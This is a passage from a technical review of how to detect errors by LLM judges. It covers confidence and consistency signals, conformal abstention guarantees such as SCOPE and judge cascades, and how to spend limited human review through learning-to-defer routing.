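These models were answering questions, not judging answers, and an AI judge may be worse at assessing its own verdicts. Ding's small comparison on exam questions, described earlier, didn't show which of the same signals was better. With older models that don't reason, the answer's probability is usually a stronger signal than agreement among samples. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods with Llama 3.2 3B on two sets of factual questions. The probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of about 0.84 on each set, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 for agreement among five samples.

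### Probabilities that are hidden or uninformative

Operators often can't get the probabilities. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that, as of March 2026, Anthropic offered no token probabilities for any Claude model, and OpenAI hid them for its reasoning models when reasoning was on. An operator may therefore have to choose between a judge that reasons and a judge whose probabilities are available. Badshah and colleagues made this trade-off when they removed the request for an explanation from the judge's prompt so that they could read the probability of the verdict directly.

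Even when verdict probabilities are available, the output format can make them poor indicators of error. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write an analysis and a verdict in JSON. At least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999, and their AUROC on three fact-checking benchmarks was only 0.37 to 0.52. The probabilities may be so high because the analysis already implies the verdict, which makes the verdict nearly certain by the time the model writes it. For three Qwen3.5 models, the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones.

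This doesn't happen in every task. Qi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on grading rubrics from Indeed, the job-search company where they work, and found its probabilities much more useful. The probabilities outperformed stated confidence on three of the four rubrics where they measured both. For example, when the judge checked whether a candidate's skills were relevant to a job, the AUROC was 0.840 for the probabilities and 0.610 for stated confidence.

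Training also distorts the probabilities. Xie and colleagues argue that ordinary training on example text teaches a model to match how often each answer occurs, while reinforcement learning pushes it towards whichever answer gets more reward. Suppose A is the right verdict on 70% of a certain type of item. A model trained to match frequencies gives A a probability of 70%, but a model rewarded only for being right does best by always choosing A, so its probability for A drifts towards 100%.

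This kind of overconfidence harms calibration more than it harms the ranking of answers by confidence. Across seven question-answering tasks, five open models had average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81, even though their calibration errors averaged 0.11 to 0.26. Further training on correct examples cut Qwen3 4B's calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Raising the AUROC required changing the model, because recalibrating its scores with an increasing function would not have reordered them.

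### Contradictions within one response

An operator can also look for inconsistency without rerunning the judge. Qi and colleagues propose a method in which the judge breaks an answer into claims, checks each one against a source and then gives a verdict. A program calculates the share of these checks that support the verdict. If the judge marks one of five claims as invented but still passes the answer, the score is 0.8. A small classifier combines this score with other clues, such as whether the judge's quotations appear in the source.

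With GPT-4.1 mini, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.72 on SummEval, 0.74 on FEVER (a set of claims about Wikipedia articles) and 0.91 on scientific claims. A method that compared five sampled analyses scored 0.58 on FEVER. On part of SummEval, it scored 0.65, slightly below the single-call method's 0.67.

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because its classifier learned from labelled examples and the rerun method did not. Not all of its success comes from detecting contradictions. On FEVER, the most useful single clue was the number of words such as "not" and "never". This count may only reflect which verdict the judge gave, and a judge can make more errors on one verdict than on the other. Still, the new method needs only one call and works with judges whose probabilities are hidden, provided that the operator can see the written analysis.

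### Cost and ties

The signals differ in cost and in how finely they can rank items. The last column of the table shows how many distinct values each signal can take when the judge chooses between two answers.

| Signal | Calls per item | Needs token probabilities | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability | 1 | Yes | Many |
| Stated confidence | 1 | No | Often few in practice |
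| Reversal after an order swap | 2 | No | 2 |
| Bidirectional preference entropy | 2 | Yes | Many |
| Stated confidence and agreement, two runs | 2 | No | More than either alone |
| Agreement over three reruns | 3 | No | 2 |
| Simulated annotators, five prompts | 5 | Only to average them | 3 with votes, many with probabilities |

Three reruns can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so each item gets one of two scores. Suppose the reruns are unanimous on 9,500 of the 10,000 items. A team with 500 slots reviews the other 500, but a team with 1,000 slots has to choose its second 500 at random from the 9,500 tied items. If the judge is less stable and splits on 2,000 items, the team with 500 slots can review only a quarter of them, chosen at random. More reruns break these ties slowly. Even after ten runs, most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's Arena-Hard verdicts were still tied at full agreement.

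Extra calls may also help very little. Jung and colleagues built a system that starts with cheap judges and moves to stronger ones when confidence is low. They set it to agree with people on at least 85% of the Chatbot Arena verdicts it accepted. Using five simulated annotators instead of one raised the share of accepted verdicts from 60.9% to 63.2% but more than quadrupled the cost.

### Which signal leads, and when

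For judges that give a verdict directly and provide usable probabilities, confidence has been a better warning than inconsistency. It costs less than counting reruns and usually ranks cases better. Averaging it over both orders of the answers has given the best results so far and also corrects some verdicts. With such a judge, a separate reversal flag may add little. Li and colleagues found that JEV reversed its verdict on 95 pairs, only 3 of which had a confidence of 0.9 or more. A rule that escalated everything below 0.9 would already have included the other 92.

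For a reasoning judge whose probabilities are hidden, the best-supported choice is to run it twice, ask for its confidence, and combine that confidence with the agreement between the runs. When the judge is comparing answers, swapping their order on the second run makes sense, although Del and colleagues did not test this. Small models that don't reason should not be asked for their confidence, and measuring their agreement across different prompts is a better use of the calls. For numerical grades, the entropy of the grades from about five repeated runs is a sensible default measure of inconsistency.

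Even a leading model can state high confidence in wrong verdicts. Li and colleagues had GPT-6 state a probability for each verdict, and it gave 0.9 or more for 25% to 41% of its errors on preference pairs, compared with 12% to 21% for JEV. Some of this gap may be due to calibration, because the comparison uses the same cut-off for both judges, and a higher cut-off for GPT-6 would correct that part. Confidence, like inconsistency, is also a weaker warning on adversarial items. The AUROC for JEV's confidence fell from 0.84 on pairs with matching styles to 0.76 on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate.

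Most of these rankings come from models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4-turbo, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. None of the studies compares probabilities, stated confidence, order swaps and reruns on the same items with a current leading judge. The ranking has already changed once. Stated confidence was almost useless for Qwen2.5 but beat self-consistency in newer reasoning models. An operator should therefore test each signal on labelled items from the actual task and count how many of the judge's errors it sends to reviewers within the review budget.

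## What do conformal methods guarantee when a judge abstains?

Conformal methods take a warning score that the operator already has, such as stated confidence or a measure of inconsistency, and use human-labelled examples to set the threshold for accepting a verdict. The judge abstains on everything else, and the operator can escalate those items. In principle, the guaranteed error rate holds even when the score is poor, but the method then accepts fewer verdicts.

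Suppose an operator using the image-editing judges described earlier wants at most 10% of accepted verdicts to be wrong, and order-swap reversals are the only warning. About 9% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's confirmed verdicts were wrong, so, leaving sampling error aside, the operator could accept all of them, which make up 92% of its verdicts. For GPT-5.5, 11% of confirmed verdicts were wrong. A reversal flag has only two values, so it can't pick out a safer group among the confirmed verdicts, and the operator would have to accept no verdicts from GPT-5.5. A finer score might let the operator accept many of the confirmed ones.

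The guarantees depend on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the labelled examples together with the new items would not change their joint distribution. The simplest way to satisfy it is to label a random sample of the items the judge will grade.

### Testing thresholds from strict to loose

Jung and colleagues have the operator choose two numbers. The first, $\alpha$, is the highest acceptable error rate among accepted verdicts, counting any disagreement with the human label as an error. The second, $\delta$, is the highest acceptable chance that the procedure picks a threshold that breaks this limit. Suppose both are 10%.

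At a given confidence threshold, the judge accepts $n$ of the labelled examples and gets $k$ of them wrong. The observed rate $k/n$ may be low by luck, so the method calculates an upper bound on the true rate:

$$\hat R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

The bound is the highest true error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability at least $\delta$. The threshold passes if the bound is no higher than $\alpha$. If the true error rate were 10%, a sample of 100 accepted verdicts would contain five or fewer errors 5.8% of the time and six or fewer 11.7% of the time. A threshold with five errors therefore passes, and one with six fails.

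The search starts with a strict threshold and loosens it step by step until one fails the test. Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck, but here that chance is at most $\delta$, because the search can only end on an unsafe threshold if the first unsafe one it reaches passes. The starting threshold must accept at least 22 labelled examples, because with fewer, even zero errors would leave the bound above 10%.

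Jung and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, the set of paired summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with people. They repeated the test 1,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of 500 labelled examples.

| Method | Verdicts accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, all verdicts | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, loosest threshold with under 10% errors on the labelled examples | 57.7% | 47.5% |
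| Three judges, thresholds set with the binomial bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method used the labelled examples but made no allowance for sampling error, and it missed the target in about half the runs. The binomial bound met the target in 90.8% of runs, consistent with the minimum of 90% guaranteed by setting $\delta$ to 10%. It accepted only slightly fewer verdicts than the third method, although the last two rows also use different judges.

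The three judges form a cascade. Mistral 7B judges each pair first and passes those below its threshold to GPT-3.5-turbo, which passes its own uncertain pairs to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo is also unsure, the cascade abstains. The method sets each judge's threshold using only the labelled examples that the earlier judges passed on. It also gives each judge a third of $\delta$, so the chance that any of the three thresholds is unsafe stays within 10%. This makes each test stricter, so 100 accepted examples may contain at most four errors. If every judge keeps its own error rate below 10%, the combined rate is also below 10%.

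A cascade can meet its target even without a strong judge. When Jung and colleagues replaced GPT-4-turbo with Mixtral, a weaker open model, the cascade met its target of 80% agreement on Chatbot Arena in 90.8% of runs. This was about as often as the original cascade, but coverage fell from 77.6% to 68.3%.

### Guarantees on average and with high probability

SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, uses a simpler test. If the judge accepts $n$ labelled examples and gets $k$ wrong, the threshold passes when

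$$k - \alpha n \le -1$$

For each threshold, the score is calculated over the accepted examples by adding $\alpha$ for every correct verdict and subtracting $1-\alpha$ for every error. The score must be at least 1, which is meant to cover the worst that a single new item could add. SCOPE chooses the loosest threshold that meets this requirement. At an $\alpha$ of 10%, 100 accepted examples may contain up to nine errors, compared with five under the binomial bound for a single judge.

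| Labelled examples accepted | Errors SCOPE allows | Errors the binomial bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Never passes |
| 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 87 |

SCOPE allows more errors because its guarantee is weaker. Suppose 100 teams each label their own sample and set their own threshold. SCOPE's guarantee covers the error rate across all the verdicts the teams accept. It would hold if half the teams had an error rate of 8% and the other half 12%, provided they accepted equal numbers of verdicts. Under the binomial method, each team has at most a 10% chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate is above 10%. An average may be enough for an operator who recalibrates every week, but one who will use a single threshold for an important decision has more reason to choose the stronger guarantee.

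Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on the same judges and pairs they had used for their warning score, with half of each sample set aside for calibration. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and dataset. A fixed confidence cut-off with no calibration gave error rates of 18% to 25% on MT-Bench.

The share of verdicts SCOPE accepted varied far more than the error rate. It was 24.6% for Qwen2.5 7B on MT-Bench and 98.3% for Qwen2.5 32B on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on 24.5% of MT-Bench pairs before any abstention, and SCOPE rejected 46% of its verdicts to meet a 10% error target. With 10,000 pairs, that would leave about 4,600 for people to review. A team that could review only 500 would have to raise the target to 20%, at which SCOPE accepted 95% of Llama's verdicts.

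### When a poor score breaks the guarantee

SCOPE's proof has a gap because it treats a new item as interchangeable with the labelled examples even after those examples have determined the threshold. The threshold is chosen because the labelled examples do well at it, so a new item may do worse. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which the rule that SCOPE borrows exceeds its target, even though all the items are independent draws from the same source.

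For example, suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of items and its warning score is useless, so the error rate is 20% at every threshold. With a 10% target, the only safe choice is to accept nothing. But SCOPE's test passes if the ten least suspect labelled verdicts all happen to be right. The chance of this is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, and the test can also pass by chance in other ways. Whenever it passes, the operator accepts some new verdicts, and 20% of them are wrong. When it fails, the operator accepts none, so the error rate among all accepted verdicts is 20%, twice the target.

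The binomial method would accept nothing in at least 90% of such samples. Its guarantee holds even with a useless score, but it loses nearly all of its coverage. With SCOPE's rule, a bad enough score can break the guarantee as well as reduce coverage, although the damage is usually small in absolute terms, because a threshold that accepts only ten of 500 labelled examples will accept only about 2% of new items.

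The possible excess error shrinks as the score gets better at ranking errors. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relates this excess to how far the threshold moves when one labelled example is added or removed. As an operator loosens the threshold, the error rate among accepted items rises with each error and falls with each correct verdict. One example can move the threshold a long way if this rate stays close to the target, but hardly matters if the rate crosses the target once and keeps rising.

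In a test on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos used 1,000 images for calibration and targeted 90% accuracy. The estimated excess was 0.006, and a rule with no correction achieved just under 90%. A high-probability method was much more conservative. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also finds that approximate control is possible if the labelled sample is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds.

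Wang and colleagues propose starting from a threshold that a separate labelled sample has shown to be safe by a margin. The operator can then loosen it by a limited number of steps. This restores the guarantee on average, but it requires more labels and gains little coverage when the starting margin is small.

Confidence scores that work well for comparing two answers can become poor when the judge has more answers to choose from. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a higher confidence threshold gave lower agreement with people, when it should give higher agreement. For Qwen2.5 72B on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of comparisons between thresholds with five candidate summaries and 34% with twenty, where a random order would give about 50%. They propose drawing up a shortlist that probably contains the human favourite, then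 letting the judge choose from it or abstain. On the shortlist, the figure was 2% with twenty candidates. If each stage has a 10% error limit, the guaranteed agreement is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. This combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist misses the favourite less often as confidence rises, which exchangeability doesn't ensure.

### Prediction sets for scores

When a judge gives scores rather than choosing between answers, a conformal method can return a range of plausible human scores. Gupta and Kumar used the most common version, split conformal prediction, alongside their count of cycles:

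1. The judge scores $n$ summaries that people have already scored from 1 to 5.
2. For each summary, the method records the residual, which is the absolute gap between the judge's score and the human score.
3. It sorts the residuals and takes the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$.
4. For a new summary with judge score $\hat y$, the prediction set is every score from 1 to 5 within $\hat q$ of $\hat y$.

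Suppose there are 99 labelled summaries and $\alpha$ is 10%, so that $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest residual. If a new summary is exchangeable with the others, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. So there is at least a 90% chance that its residual is no larger than $\hat q$ and the set contains the human score. This bound does not depend on how the judge works or how its errors are distributed.

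Papers on conformal prediction call this 90% "coverage", meaning how often the set contains the right score, not the share of verdicts that an operator accepts. Sets can reach 90% coverage and still be too wide to be useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) points out that limiting the error rate among accepted answers is a separate goal.

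### Does a wide set mark a hard item?

Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting a judge's score when the prediction set contains one or two values and considering human review when it contains all five. In their data, the set's width had a correlation of 0.576 with the size of the judge's error, across 1,918 observations from four judges and four criteria. They conclude that width shows how hard an individual document is to judge.

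The method can't support this conclusion, because each combination of judge and criterion has a single threshold. Once that threshold is fixed, the width depends only on the judge's score.

| Threshold | Width if the judge gives 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

With a threshold of 2, every summary that scores 3 gets a set containing all five scores, however easy it is to judge. Sets for scores of 1 and 5 are narrower only because the scale ends there. Under the suggested rule, the operator would send every summary that scores 3 to a person and never accept a score outright. With a threshold of 1, the operator would accept every score of 1 or 5 and send nothing for review.

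The pooled correlation between set width and error comes largely from differences between criteria. If a judge makes bigger errors on fluency than on relevance, fluency gets a larger threshold and therefore wider sets. Pooling the two criteria then produces a correlation even if width is uninformative within each one. Within a single criterion, the correlations were 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. These results can help an operator decide which criteria need more human grading, but they are little help in choosing which summaries to review on a given criterion.

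Even those figures combine four judges with different thresholds. For single judges on coherence, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to 0.18, and the clearest exception was Qwen 2.5 72B on consistency, at 0.65. A correlation like this can arise without any information about how difficult individual summaries are to judge. If people give nearly every summary a 5, a judge's 5 is usually right, while a 3 is usually two points off and also gets a wider set. In that case, a reviewer could identify the likely errors from the judge's score alone.

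Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tended to give wide sets to the same summaries, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 on three of the criteria. They take this as further evidence that width measures difficulty. But judges that give similar scores to a summary will automatically give it sets of similar width. The highest correlation, 0.81 between GPT-4o mini and Mistral on fluency, must come from very few summaries, because both judges' sets contained an average of 4.99 of the five values.

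The width of the prediction set could identify hard items if the method used a warning score for each item. One common approach divides each residual by that score, $u(x)$, before setting the threshold $\hat q$. The prediction set contains every value within $\hat q \cdot u(x)$ of the judge's score. Suppose two summaries both receive a 3 and $\hat q$ is 1.2. If repeated grades barely vary for the first summary, its $u(x)$ might be 0.5, so the range extends 0.6 either side of 3 and the set contains only 3. If the grades vary widely for the second, its $u(x)$ might be 1.5, so the range extends 1.8 either side and the set contains 2, 3 and 4.

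Inconsistency could serve as $u(x)$ here, and the containment guarantee would hold even if inconsistency did not predict error. But unless it did, the wide sets would not reliably fall on the items where the judge is likely to be wrong.

### Intervals that vary between items

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, built intervals that vary between items with the same score. They recorded the judge's token probabilities for each possible score, or the raw values behind them. They used these to estimate a range for the human score, then adjusted the range using labelled examples. An item for which the judge favours 2 and 4 about equally can therefore get a different interval from one for which it strongly favours 3.

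Sheng and colleagues compared nine conformal methods using three judges. Their data included all 1,600 summaries in SummEval, from which Gupta and Kumar took their sample. Both studies used GPT-4o mini and aimed for 90% containment, but they reached opposite conclusions about which criteria were most uncertain. The table gives the average width of the ranges. Its second column comes from R2CCP, which Sheng and colleagues thought best balanced width and containment.

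| Criterion | Gupta and Kumar | Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Coherence | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Consistency | 3.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Fluency | 4.0 points | 0.9 points |

The likely reason is that the judge has a bias that labelled examples can correct. In Sheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini's fluency scores were 1.98 points away from the human average. Gupta and Kumar centred each set on the judge's score, so a judge that was consistently two points too low would need a threshold of at least 2. Sheng and colleagues instead learned how the judge's output relates to the human score, so the interval can move to where the human scores are. The studies also used different prompts and samples, which may explain some of the gap.

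The midpoint of the new interval was only 0.49 points from the human fluency score on average, but its rank correlation with human scores was just 0.33, up from 0.22 for the judge's original scores. People gave most summaries similar marks for fluency, so a method can predict those marks closely without ranking the summaries well. Wide sets on fluency therefore don't necessarily mean people should grade it. An operator should first correct the judge's average bias, which takes some labelled examples but no review of individual items.

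The intervals were less reliable on four sets of reasoning problems with only about 200 examples each. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one method's intervals contained the human score 69% to 79% of the time. Sheng and colleagues suggest the labelled samples were too small, but the standard guarantee holds on average for samples of any size, so sample size alone shouldn't cause such a large shortfall. One possible explanation is that some methods used the same examples to fit the model and to set the interval.

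Rounding each interval's endpoints to possible ratings helped, because many human scores had fallen just outside. For one combination of judge and method, the share of intervals containing the human score rose from 86% to 95.5%. Sheng and colleagues suggest treating a wide interval as a warning to the operator. But their main comparisons measure the intervals' average width and how often they contain the human score, not whether the items with the widest intervals have the largest errors.

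### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees are averages over items. A 90% guarantee could be met by 99% on 8,000 easy items and 54% on 2,000 hard ones. If the hard items share a known feature, such as being mathematics questions, the operator can calibrate them separately, but each group needs its own labelled examples.

The verdicts closest to the threshold are also much less reliable than the average accepted verdict. When Badshah and colleagues relaxed the target error rate from 10% to 15%, coverage for Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench rose from 54.3% to 79.0%. If the error rates were close to their targets, about 26% of the newly accepted verdicts were wrong, which an operator who sees only the overall 15% might not realise.

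Exchangeability can fail when the operator changes the judge or the prompt, or when new kinds of questions arrive. It also fails when someone selects answers because the judge rates them highly, as in the earlier two-judge example. Some changes do little harm. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The cascade still met an 85% target in 91% of runs, although coverage fell to 55.4%, from 63.2% without the change. A shift to new chatbots on the same site is milder than a deliberate attack.

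The guarantees treat the human label as the truth. Jung and colleagues use the majority choice when several people have judged a pair, but their Chatbot Arena data has only one label per pair. On an ambiguous item, the guarantee therefore covers agreement with a narrow majority or a single annotator, which doesn't show that the verdict was right.

Many of the tests also leave out pairs that people called ties. Badshah and colleagues removed them from all three main datasets. An operator can't do that with new pairs, because people haven't judged them yet. A threshold set on pairs without ties may therefore not be valid for new pairs that include them. Jung and colleagues kept ties in one test, on the Auto-J benchmark, where GPT-4-turbo agreed with people only 63.2% of the time. The cascade met an 80% target in 90.2% of runs, but it accepted only 42.6% of verdicts.

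A guarantee on accepted verdicts also doesn't show whether people would do better on the rest. For Llama on MT-Bench, the published error rates imply that the judge was wrong on roughly 40% of the pairs that SCOPE rejected at the 10% target, so reviewers would have to be right on more than about 60% of them to beat the judge. Jung and colleagues found 81.5% human agreement on their escalated chatbot pairs, but that figure can't be compared directly with the 60%, because each person's vote counted towards the majority. With three to five people per pair, random votes would have agreed with the majority 69% to 75% of the time. To find out whether review helps, the operator needs to compare reviewers' verdicts with independent labels on the pairs where the judge abstained.

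## How should a limited number of human reviews be spent?

A threshold with a guarantee determines which verdicts to accept, but it can reject far more than people can review. The operator then has to choose which rejected verdicts to send for review, and human review doesn't always help most with the most doubtful ones.

### The value of one review

Suppose the judge is right on an item with probability $a$, a reviewer is right with probability $h$, and a wrong verdict costs $s$. If the reviewer's verdict replaces the judge's, the expected benefit is the stakes times the difference in accuracy:

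$$V = s\,(h-a)$$

The judge can fail in different ways on items with equal stakes. When an item is a near-tie, the judge is guessing, and a person does only slightly better. On a difficult item, the judge gives the same verdict every time but is often wrong.

| Item | Judge right | Person right | Extra correct verdicts per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 50% | 55% | 5 |
| Stable but difficult | 65% | 80% | 15 |

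Reviewing a stable item is three times as useful as reviewing a near-tie. But a queue sorted by reversals puts the near-ties first, and reviewers may never reach the stable items. Near-ties would deserve priority only if errors on them did more than three times as much harm, or if a person could settle each one in less than a third of the time. Such a time saving is unlikely, since Feng and colleagues' annotators took longer over close pairs.

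Nobody knows $h$ and $a$ for a single item, so the operator has to estimate them for groups, such as mathematics questions on which the judge reversed. The operator gives a sample from each group to both the judge and the reviewers, then checks their answers against trusted ones. With 100 items in a group, a measured advantage of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so only a few broad groups are practical.

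### Chow's rule and learning to defer

In 1957, C. K. Chow studied when a classifier should decline to answer. Chow's rule assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a loss of $c$ to declining, with no term for the reviewer, and the classifier declines when its chance of being right is below $1-c$.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for passing an item from one model to a second, more expensive one. The same mathematics applies when the second decider is a person. If calling on the second decider costs $c$, the first should pass the item on when

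$$h(x) - a(x) > c$$

Chow's rule is the special case in which the second decider is always right ($h = 1$), which gives $a < 1-c$. Sorting by the judge's confidence works whenever sorting by $a$ and sorting by $a-h$ give the same order, as they do when the reviewer is equally accurate on every item. In the table above, they give opposite orders.

Jitkrittum and colleagues describe two situations in which routing items by confidence wastes the second decider's time. One is when labels are noisy. If an item's label is essentially random, both deciders are at chance, but the first decider's low confidence still sends the item to the second. This happens with near-ties and ambiguous items. The other is when the reviewer is a specialist. Suppose the AI judge judges 70% of medical answers and 60% of mathematics answers correctly, while a doctor reviewing them gets 90% and 50% right. Routing by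 confidence sends the doctor the mathematics answers, where each review makes the verdicts worse on average.

Learning to defer trains the router (the program that decides who judges an item) on the errors of both deciders. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the router sends item $x$ to the person and 0 if it accepts the judge's verdict. Training tries to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge wrong}] + r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{person wrong}]\big]$$

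so the router pays for the judge's mistakes on the items it keeps and for the person's mistakes on the items it sends. A computer can't minimise this directly because the choice is all-or-nothing. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) introduced a smooth substitute with the same optimum. It treats "defer" as one more possible label. On every training example, the model learns to raise its score for the correct label, and on examples that the person got right, it also learns to raise its score for "defer". With several reviewers, the best rule is to follow whoever is most likely to be right on the item, as *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) shows.

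An operator who can't retrain the judge can still train a separate router to decide which cases go to a human. One of the versions that Jitkrittum and colleagues tested is trained on a target of +1 when only the second decider is right, −1 when only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. It sends an item to the second decider when the predicted value exceeds the cost of doing so. For an AI judge, the router could use reversals and confidence as inputs. The training data is the expensive part because each example needs the judge's verdict, a reviewer's verdict and an independent correct answer.

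### A test with 1,918 fact-checks

The fullest test of a simple routing rule comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini model had given to users. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater assessed each sentence 50 times, each time breaking it into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations and giving a rating. Its verdict was the most common rating among the runs that passed a format check, and its confidence was the share of those runs that gave that rating. Because this confidence measures self-agreement, the study is also a direct test of escalation by inconsistency.

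The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual people, recruited online for general competence and not for fact-checking skill, were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But when the human majority vote was used only for sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's ratings were used for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The second row of the table was calculated from the published figures.

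| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

According to Jain and colleagues, the gain occurred because the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well and human accuracy fell less than the AI's as that confidence dropped.

Self-agreement was good at finding errors here. The 280 sentences were 15% of the set but contained about 111 of the AI's 236 errors. People were less good at fixing them and added only about 30 correct verdicts on net. Perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy to about 93.5%. The majority votes used about 5.5 ratings per sentence, so at the raters' average speed, the 280 sentences would take about 60 hours, or two hours for each additional correct verdict.

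The 89.3% may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, so the improvement didn't depend on choosing one exact value.

### What should the reviewer see?

Showing reviewers the AI's work might make them more accurate, but it is risky on escalated items, where the AI is wrong unusually often. Jain and colleagues assigned separate groups of raters to ten conditions, one with no help and nine with different kinds of help. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters the search results with selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3%. No other kind of help made a statistically significant improvement.

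The reason is that the effect of the AI's help depended on whether the AI was right. With quotations alone, raters improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI was right, and did no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). When the AI's reasoning and verdict were added, raters reached 86% where the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored the long text.

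When people saw the quotations and decided by majority vote, accuracy reached 84.5% on the 280 sentences and 91.3% on the whole set. Some of that increase probably came from practice, because the researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before and compared it with a round of less experienced raters. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing still helped, with accuracy reaching 90.3%, but the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the AI's full analysis, with its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the routed sentences.

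People can also defer to an AI verdict after reaching a different one themselves. In an audit for *Before You Continue* (2026), which tests chatbots' safety awareness, an annotator labelled items without seeing the AI judge's label, then saw it and could click to agree. On 75 of 360 items, the annotator clicked to agree after first choosing a different label. The audit's statistics exclude these clicks. One annotator isn't enough to estimate a general rate, and some of the clicks may have been reasonable changes of mind.

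Deference reduces the value of a review directly. If a reviewer adopts the judge's verdict on a random share $d$ of items and decides the rest independently, the gain per review falls from $h-a$ to

$$(1-d)(h-a)$$

If reviewers defer to the judge on a fifth of items, the 15-point gain on difficult items falls to 12 points. The loss is larger if they defer mostly when a wrong verdict looks convincing. The safest procedure is to give reviewers access to the sources but withhold the judge's verdict at least until they have recorded their own.

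### Tired reviewers

Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly identified) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. They also found nine annotators in a well-known set of human image labels who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the two halves of a session. They selected these annotators for their drop in accuracy, so the figure isn't typical.

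If fatigue lowered a reviewer's accuracy by 11 points, the reviewer would be right 69% of the time on the difficult items in the first table, compared with 65% for the judge. That would remove nearly three-quarters of the benefit of escalating those items. On near-ties, the tired reviewer would do worse than the judge.

Mou and colleagues built a router that accounts for this. It receives the reviewer's most recent result with each new item and keeps a memory of earlier results, so it can send fewer items to someone who has started making mistakes. It consistently beat routers that ignored time, but the tests used simulated reviewers. It also needs prompt feedback on whether each human verdict was right. A team without that feedback can mix in some items with known answers, put the most valuable items early in each session, and keep sessions short.

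### Routing preference labels between models and people

Developers face the same choice when they collect preferences for training. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on GPT-4o's verdicts on every pair of answers, then looked for pairs on which the reward model scored GPT-4o's preferred answer lower than the other, or only slightly higher. This is another kind of inconsistency, between a judge's verdict on one pair and the pattern in its other verdicts.

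The method keeps GPT-4o's verdict on pairs where the reward model strongly agrees and reverses it, without any review, where the reward model strongly disagrees. People judge the pairs where the disagreement is just too weak to trigger a reversal. The reward model then trains again on the human labels and the safest machine labels, and the process repeats.

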